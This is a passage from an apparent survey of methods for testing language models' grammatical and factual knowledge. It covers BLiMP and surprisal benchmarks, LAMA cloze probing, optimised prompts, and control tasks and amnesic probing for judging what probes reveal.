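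The last row of the table shows how word frequency can distort a score. A negative polarity item is a word such as "ever" or "any" that needs a negation or a similar expression, so "Most students have ever lived here" is ungrammatical. The 5-gram model gave the correct sentence the higher probability in only 6% of such pairs, apparently because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The LSTM did seem to distinguish the sentences when it reached "ever", but not by enough to outweigh the difference in probability at the beginning, so its score of 40% understates what it had learned.

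The LSTM's accuracy also depended on the verb. In simple agreement, it was always right about "is" and "are", but only 60% of the time about "swims". Marvin and Linzen point out that this wouldn't happen if its knowledge of syntax were fully abstract.

### BLiMP and tests in other languages

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the acceptable sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

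| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Verbs and their objects | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

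Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. "Which bikes is John fixing?" is grammatical, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not. The human scores are for individuals. The majority answer among 20 people matched the labels 96.4% of the time.

A good score in one area doesn't prove that a model has learned the general rule. A clause must have a gap in place of its object after a question word such as "what", as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", but cannot have one after "that". The models mostly detected when a necessary gap was missing, but failed when a gap appeared where it shouldn't. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models' success doesn't come from a general rule linking question words to gaps.

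These scores are now out of date. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, a 2025 comparison of 32 open models, reports high BLiMP scores across the group. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends minimal pairs to many other languages, and these tests are also fairly easy for models. According to *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), Goldfish models, which have only 125 million parameters and are each trained on one language, average 95.8% across European languages.

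Results for less common languages depend on more than a model's size. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark of polarity items, reports that on the Icelandic part of MultiBLiMP, a Goldfish model scored 98.4%, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 91.0%, and OLMo 32B 79.7%. Polarity items are harder. In Greek, six models averaged 98.6% on MultiBLiMP and 87.5% on polarity items. EuroLLM 9B got only 6.4% of the 47 Icelandic polarity pairs right. A score so far below chance means the model consistently gives the wrong sentence the higher probability, perhaps because of word frequency, as with the 5-gram model's 6%.

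### Surprisal at a critical region

Comparing surprisal at one chosen place in a sentence avoids some of these distortions. The online platform SyntaxGym collects 34 sets of such tests for English. Each test checks whether surprisal in a particular region differs between versions of a sentence as predicted. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes six groups of these test sets, based on what they require of a model.

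Some of the tests use garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong analysis that a later word rules out. In the classic example "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". Adding "that was" prevents the mistake, and so does replacing "raced" with "ridden", which can only be a participle. Here are invented surprisals for "fell":

| Version | Words before "fell" | Surprisal (bits) |
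|---|---|---|
| A | The horse raced past the barn | 12 |
| B | The horse that was raced past the barn | 7 |
| C | The horse ridden past the barn | 8 |
| D | The horse that was ridden past the barn | 6.5 |

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) sets three conditions for this type of test. Surprisal must be lower in B than in A, it must be lower in C than in A, and the difference between C and D must be smaller than the difference between A and B. This model meets all three, with a difference of 1.5 between C and D and 5 between A and B. A model whose surprisal fell by the same amount whenever "that was" was added would fail the third condition.

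A model must meet every condition of a test to pass it, so chance accuracy averages only about 25%, according to *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (2020). This requirement also prevents a model from scoring well through a simple bias, such as always preferring plural verbs.

People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers can also use surprisal to compare models with readers. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects via Surprisal* (2026) reports that recent models severely underestimate how difficult people find garden-path sentences. Fine-tuning on these sentences produced a model whose surprisals fit human reading times, so the mismatch doesn't show that surprisal is the wrong measure.

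### Tests from studies of the brain

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) takes its tests from experiments on how people predict words. These experiments used a cloze task, in which people complete a sentence without time pressure, and also measured the N400, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and reflects how well the word fits the context. Ettinger chose experiments in which people's cloze responses showed distinctions that did not appear in the N400, expecting these distinctions to be hard for a language model too.

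One test required BERT to infer a missing word from everyday knowledge. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber and asks to borrow something from a neighbour. The larger BERT's top guesses for the missing object were a car, a house, a room, a truck and an apartment, which fit the request but not the task of cutting lumber. Across the 34 items, people's preferred word was BERT's first choice in 35.3% and among its top five in 52.9%.

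Another test reversed who did what to whom. BERT gave "served" a higher probability after "which customer the waitress had" than after "which waitress the customer had". The probability was higher for the sensible order in 86.4% of such items, but the difference exceeded 0.01 in only 43.2%. People's answers differed by 0.233 on average.

The best-known result is that adding "not" to a simple sentence did not change which completion BERT preferred. It preferred "bird" to "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Across all the sentences of this type, it chose the true completion whenever the sentence was affirmative and the false one whenever it was negated.

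BERT did better with sentences people might actually say, such as one about smokers not finding it easy to quit. The larger BERT preferred the true completion in all the negated sentences of this kind, but in none of the less natural ones. This additional set had only 16 items. Ettinger suggests that BERT had probably seen more statements like the natural ones during training.

The failure on simple sentences shows that BERT's predictions don't track whether the completed sentence is true, but it is weaker evidence that BERT ignores negation altogether. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so even a model that handled "not" correctly might give "tree" a low probability. The human N400 is also smaller for "bird" than for "tree" in these sentences, although people know that "a robin is not a bird" is false.

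### Objections to the tests

BLiMP's sentences are generated from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that they are often implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability should still reflect the grammar. This answers the objection about implausibility but not the one about variety.

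Another problem is that researchers choose the verbs by hand. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) proposes two scores that use many more verbs. One gives every verb equal weight, and the other measures how likely the model is to produce a correctly inflected verb. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet":

| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form |
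|---|---|---|
| be | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| rust | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| jangle | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The model gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one for only one verb in three. But the correct forms have 0.302 of the total probability of 0.326, so the model would inflect the verb correctly about 93% of the time. Real models also produced correct forms with high probability, but their agreement was less reliable for unlikely verbs. The equal-weight score is better for judging whether a model has learned a general rule, and the probability-weighted score is better for predicting what it will write.

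Many researchers now ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that such answers were generally worse than judgements based on the models' probabilities. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because the model may have failed to interpret the question or to report what it has learned. This makes it harder to test commercial models whose developers limit access to their probabilities.

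### Five tests of the same knowledge

Behavioural tests and probes can give different results even for a single rule. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) used five methods to test BERT's knowledge of negative polarity items in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*. They generated 136,000 sentences with nine kinds of licensor, such as negation, "only" and questions.

A polarity item must also be within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor affects. "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is acceptable. Moving "ever" in front of "wonder" puts it outside the scope of "whether" and makes the sentence unacceptable.

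| Method | What BERT has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | A fine-tuned classifier labels single sentences | Perfect on licensors it was trained on, weaker on some new ones |
| Absolute minimal pairs | The classifier labels both sentences correctly | Weaker when the licensor or scope differs |
| Gradient minimal pairs | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect |
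| Cloze test | BERT predicts a hidden word without extra training | 76% to 93% for the polarity item, more variable for the licensor |
| Probing | A probe detects the licensor, the polarity item or the scope | Nearly perfect for the licensor, inconsistent for scope |

Suppose the classifier gives the acceptable sentence a score of 0.9 and the unacceptable one 0.7, and accepts anything above 0.5. These scores pass the gradient test because the acceptable sentence scores higher, but fail the absolute test because the classifier accepts both sentences. The gradient test is strictly easier, so it hides differences between licensors that the other methods reveal.

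The probe's success with licensors is less impressive than it looks, because a probe on static embeddings did equally well. BERT did better than the static embeddings at detecting scope, which requires at least some information about word order. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods, since a model with weaknesses may still score high on one of them, and a low score may only mean that the test was too hard.

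### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

If probes measure a model's knowledge of syntax, models with better probe scores should also do better on grammatical tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, using Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts each word's head. Each probe was scored by the share of correct links it recovered from BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and the study tested whether this score predicted the model's accuracy on BLiMP.

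None of the three probes did so to a statistically significant degree. For the structural probe, recovering ten percentage points more links was associated with only about 1.3 points more accuracy (p = 0.117), and its scores explained about 5% of the variation between models. Among the individual areas of grammar, only reflexive pronoun agreement showed a significant relationship.

Even that link may be spurious. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe to predict the distances between static embeddings, a task that involves no syntax. Its scores were significantly related to accuracy on irregular verb forms, which shows that a probe's scores can predict success on a single task without measuring the relevant knowledge.

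A minimal pair usually depends on a single link in the tree, such as the one between subject and verb, so the researchers checked whether the structural probe found this link in four difficult sets of sentences. In three of them, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in roughly 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses differ.

The results show that a structural probe's score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar. They don't rule out a relationship between the two, because most of the models did well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to predict, and 32 models are few for detecting a weak effect.

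Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes for the verb's number were more accurate on sentences where their LSTM chose the right verb. They compared sentences within one model and probed the exact property that the choice depends on, whereas a structural probe has to recover the whole tree. When Agarwal and colleagues compared sentences within each model, the structural probe still rarely did better where the model was right. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets gave significant evidence that it did for at least five models.

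## Evidence from fill-in-the-blank questions: models as knowledge bases

Asking a model to predict a missing word can also test its knowledge of facts. A model that completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" seems to have learned where Dante was born. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned tens of thousands of facts into such cloze prompts to find out whether language models could replace knowledge bases, which store facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence).

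### How LAMA works

The LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test draws on four sources. Google-RE covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. T-REx covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. ConceptNet covers common-sense facts, such as that ravens can fly. The fourth source is 305 questions from SQuAD, which the researchers rewrote as statements with a blank. For Google-RE and T-REx, they wrote one template per relation and inserted each subject.

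Every correct answer is a single token, because longer answers require extra settings that would affect the score. All the models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest probability, averaged over relations.

For comparison, Petroni and colleagues used a relation extractor, a program trained to find facts in text. They gave it Wikipedia sentences known to express the facts and helped it match names, so it could get credit for finding the right type of relation in a sentence even with the wrong subject or object. For the SQuAD questions, they used DrQA, a trained system that searches Wikipedia for answers. The table gives the scores in percent.

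| Source | Facts | Always the commonest answer | Extractor or DrQA | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one (capital of) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one (place of birth) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many (shares border with) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
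| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

Petroni and colleagues conclude that BERT contains "relational knowledge competitive with traditional NLP methods", even when those methods get help with matching names. This claim is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because the comparison is with an automatic extractor that was wrong about two-thirds of the time on T-REx. They suggest that models trained on more and more text might become an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text, but they also warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

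The LAMA benchmark counts some of BERT's correct answers as wrong. For "Birds have ___", BERT-large's first choice was "wings", but the listed answer was "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA for this. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid answers before ranking, but this helps only when the data list those answers.

### One prompt gives only a lower bound

A model may fail to produce a fact because the template is badly worded. Petroni and colleagues therefore described their scores as a lower bound on what the models know. Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019). BERT's first choice was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___" but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "___ released the DirectX".

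Jiang and colleagues collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back, then used separate facts from Wikidata to select the best ones. On T-REx, choosing the best template for each relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%. Even a one-word change could have a large effect, as when replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the template for athletes' positions added 23 points.

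The lower-bound argument assumes that a correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact. If the model can guess, even the original score may be too high, and a better template may only produce better guesses.

### Guessing from names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed in *E-BERT* that many answers are easy to guess from the subject's name. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

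They removed two kinds of question from LAMA. In the first kind, the subject's name contains the answer, as when the question asks who makes the Apple Watch. This was the case for 81% of the questions about manufacturers. In the second kind, BERT could infer the answer from a person's name. To find these questions, they had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" for each part of the name, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three predictions for either part.

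On Google-RE and T-REx combined, filtering lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 20.2% and BERT-large's from 30.6% to 23.0%. The scores probably fell because the models lost the help of the names, rather than because the remaining questions were harder. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The filter may still remove facts that BERT had learned, since a person can have a typically French name and be well known for speaking French.

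### Always answering the commonest city

A model can also guess without using the subject at all. Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 100 people. One model always answers "Paris", and another has learned the birthplaces of 40% of the people from each city and gets the rest wrong:

| City | People | Correct, always "Paris" | Correct, 40% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| London | 20 | 0 | 8 |
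| Rome | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Vienna | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Florence | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 |

The first model scores ten points higher although it has learned nothing about any of the people. If we instead average the five cities' separate scores, the first model gets 20% and the second 40%. A test with 20 people from each city would give the same two scores.

In the Google-RE part of LAMA, always giving the most common birthplace is right only 4.6% of the time. Other relations are more lopsided. French is the answer to about 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated scores in which every distinct answer counts equally. Always giving the most common answer then fell from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-base fell only from 31.1% to 22.8%. BERT must therefore do more than repeat the most common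 answer, though this calculation doesn't rule out guessing from names.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a test with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large scored 16.5% on it, down from 30.4% on LAMA. The five most common answers to each relation covered only 8% of the new questions on average, but BERT gave one of its five most common predictions for 52% of them, almost the same share as on LAMA. Its predictions therefore stayed much the same even though the correct answers were spread more evenly.

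Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. They conclude that the prompt largely determines the answer and that earlier scores mostly measured how well prompts matched the test's answers.

This conclusion is somewhat too strong. The balanced test contains more rare answers, which are harder even for a model that has learned facts, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on objects that appeared more often in its training data. BERT's score of 16.5% is also far above the 1.7% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Its answers evidently depend on the subject, but less than the LAMA scores suggest.

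Giving BERT a solved example first, such as Obama's birthplace, helped it choose the right type of answer, but not the right answer within that type. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions a related hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues (2021) that models choose among words of the right type by their similarity to the subject, much like a nearest-neighbour search in static embeddings.

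### Prompts that learn the answers

Templates chosen for their high scores can exploit these patterns. Cao and colleagues compared templates for the relation between people and the places where they worked. On LAMA, "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the cities the model predicts from it match the test's answers better.

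Later methods tuned prompts even more closely to the training facts. AutoPrompt (2020) searches for words that make the correct answers more probable, and the resulting prompts are often gibberish. Its prompt for the position a person held, which includes the words "explorers voting municipal", produces "bishop" for every person in the test.

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) introduced OptiPrompt, which doesn't need words at all. It places several trainable vectors between the subject s and the blank, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise

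L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(blank = o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

where the sum runs over all the pairs of subject s and correct object o in the training set D. This raised BERT-base's score on T-REx to 48.6%.

The vectors, like a probe's weights, are trained on labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what they learned from those examples rather than what the model had stored. Training on some facts can help predict others, even though John Donne's birthplace can't be inferred from Dante's. A simple classifier that uses only the words in the subject's name scored 24.6% after training on the same kind of facts. It learned, for instance, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA.

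Zhong and colleagues therefore trained prompts for a BERT with random weights, which can't have stored any facts. On a slightly smaller set of questions, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with this network and 50.8% with the trained BERT-base. Nearly all the random network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. Training had tuned the prompt vectors to push the network towards that word whatever the subject. This control serves the same purpose as the untrained baselines for probes.

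Prompts may make better use of the training data with a trained model, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give the share of facts that BERT has stored. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the questions into easy and hard ones. A question counts as easy if the simple classifier can answer it, or if a BERT with random weights or random word vectors can answer it after fine-tuning on the training facts. The scores below are for BERT-base, in percent.

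| Prompts | Easy | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues' templates | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single templates | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gains 27 points over the original templates on the easy questions but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement could come from its training data. OptiPrompt gains almost nine points on the hard questions, which is better evidence that a prompt can retrieve facts the original templates missed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the hard questions may contain patterns that the three control models failed to learn.

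Even a readable template can exploit such patterns. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of people for whom BERT predicted "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. The correct share was 27.3%. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, recommends considering both the answer distribution and the model's training text when judging such scores.

### Paraphrases, negation and distracting words

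If a model has stored a fact, rewording the question shouldn't change its answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 relations and compared a model's answers to every pair of paraphrases. Suppose a model is given four templates about which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*, and it answers NBC for three and ABC for the fourth. Three of the six pairs agree, so its consistency is 50%.

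They measured consistency on the 31 relations with only one correct answer per subject, and restricted the models' choices to objects that occur in the relation. BERT-large had 48.1% accuracy with the original templates and 61.1% consistency. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly with at least one template, but only 29.5% with every template. A baseline that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent and has 23.1% accuracy.

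The 65.7% figure is generous because a model gets about nine chances to guess each fact, while the 29.5% figure is strict because a model that fails on one awkward template fails the whole fact. Further training on paraphrases of three relations raised BERT-base's consistency on 25 other relations from 58.2% to 64.0%, but it didn't improve question answering on SQuAD.

Wording still affects current models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13% in models with one, three and eight billion parameters. A model that had firmly learned the right answer shouldn't be affected. Frontier models show the same sensitivity.

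Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, changed LAMA's prompts in some ways that should alter the answer and others that shouldn't. For the first kind, they inserted a negation such as "not", extending Ettinger's small negation test to tens of thousands of sentences. BERT-large's first choice stayed the same in 45% of the prompts for many-to-one relations in T-REx. The model completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

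Kassner and Schütze tested whether negation is hard to learn because it is rare in ordinary text. They trained a BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training but only 20% of new ones, even though the new ones followed from patterns in the training text. After fine-tuning to classify sentences as true or false, it classified all the new ones correctly. Rarity therefore can't explain the failure, at least in this tiny language, and the network could learn negation when trained on the distinction directly.

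They also put a distracting word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. The table shows how often the model then answered incorrectly on many-to-one relations in T-REx, with examples for "Munich is located in ___".

| Distraction | Example | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| Correct answer for another subject | Somalia? | 48.3 |
| One of BERT's own top wrong answers | Prussia? | 59.9 |
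| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2 |

Kassner and Schütze take this as evidence that BERT matches patterns instead of recalling facts. But BERT had answered all these questions correctly without the distraction, so the results show more directly that a distraction easily outweighs a stored association. Words that have just appeared in a text often appear again, so repeating them is a sensible way to predict ordinary text.

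### What a model encodes and what it generates

Researchers now usually ask language models questions directly instead of using cloze prompts, but a wrong answer still doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) combines behavioural tests with a probe to measure how often a model encodes an answer that it doesn't give.

They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question q, with a set A of correct answers and a set B of plausible wrong ones, the score is

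K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| · |B|)

where a comes from A, b comes from B, and S is some way of scoring an answer. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three of these: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model has to judge the answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and answer.

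One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Here are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
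| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Scoring answers by the probability of generating them ranks three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), scoring by the probability of "True" ranks five correctly (K = 0.625), and the probe ranks all eight correctly (K = 1).

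The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7% to 9% of the questions, depending on the conditions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't generated it in 1,000 attempts.

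This limits how much a probe can improve a model's answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. If the missing correct answers had been added to the samples, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

Unlike the external scores, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it could have picked up general patterns, such as which record labels are common, as optimised prompts do. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess and by comparing answers to the same question. The training examples should also have worked against their most surprising result, because the correct examples were the models' own first choices, which did little to train the probe to favour answers that a model almost never produces.

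Some of the gap may still come from the probe's training, but the results are good evidence that these models encode facts they don't express. The study covers only models with seven to nine billion parameters, because sampling and labelling so many answers is expensive. The gap may be different in the much larger models of 2026.

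## Interventions and surveys: is decodable information used?

Many probing studies conclude that a model uses a property because a probe can predict that property from the model's vectors. This conclusion can be wrong even when the probe is accurate. The probe may have learned the property from its own training labels. The vectors may instead contain something correlated with the property, as a word's position in a sentence is with its grammatical function. Or the model may encode the property without using it, because its training didn't require it to discard the information.

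### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task, like Bisazza and Tump's test, gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears.

The table gives their results, in percent, for probes on ELMo's first layer. It includes each probe's selectivity, which is the gap between its scores on the real and the random labels.

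| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds only 0.1 points on the real labels but more than 21 on the random ones. Low selectivity means only that a probe could have memorised its answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so memorising alone is the best strategy.

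Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose that Alice has a model's vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the labels. In one version, Alice sends them in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

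L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(block i + 1 | vectors, probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early blocks, which lengthens the message.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe got 97.5% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 91.9% of the random ones, but the real tags took 96,000 bits to describe and the random ones took 515,000. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags had the shorter description. Zhang and Bowman's probes showed a similar effect when trained on only 1% of the data.

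Researchers still use such controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results outperform this control. But such controls test only what a probe reads from the vectors, and the model may not use that information.

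### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders for natural language inference on data in which one property never varied, so it couldn't help them distinguish entailment from contradiction. In one version, every sentence had its main verb in the past tense. Other versions had only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, the researchers trained encoders on equally large samples in which the property varied.

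The table shows how accurately a probe then predicted each property on new sentences, for an LSTM encoder that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%. The encoders in the last two columns started from random word vectors instead of GloVe vectors.

| Property | Varied, GloVe | Constant, GloVe | Varied, random | Constant, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
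| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Keeping the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the encoder's pretrained GloVe vectors, so a probe on such a model also measures information the word vectors acquired from a different training task. Without GloVe, the probes still beat chance by 13 to 19 points.

The control is imperfect because the automatic rule that selected the sentences agreed with existing labels only 88% to 89% of the time when Ravichander and colleagues checked it. Some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably remained in the training data.

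Their artificial task avoids this problem. An encoder reads two strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the model decides whether they start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. The *c* was useless for the task, but a probe could detect it in the encoder's vectors with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller encoders, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant information.

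### Removing a property: amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT-base with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes each vector's component along the direction defined by the classifier's weights. Acevedo and colleagues later used the same formula to remove syntax from DeepSeek-V3's vectors.

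After its direction is removed from the vectors, the classifier can no longer tell the labels apart, but a new one may still succeed by using another direction. The experimenters therefore train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. For 12 broad parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

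BERT's output layer then predicts the word from what is left of the vector. Removing hundreds of directions would harm the predictions whatever information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, random directions removed (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
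|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than the majority baseline of about 59%, yet removing this information did not reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model also uses dependency labels, but the evidence is weak because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much.

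Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage (p = 0.87). This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, since there were only six properties and the removals differed greatly in size. But the phrase boundaries alone show that a high probing score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

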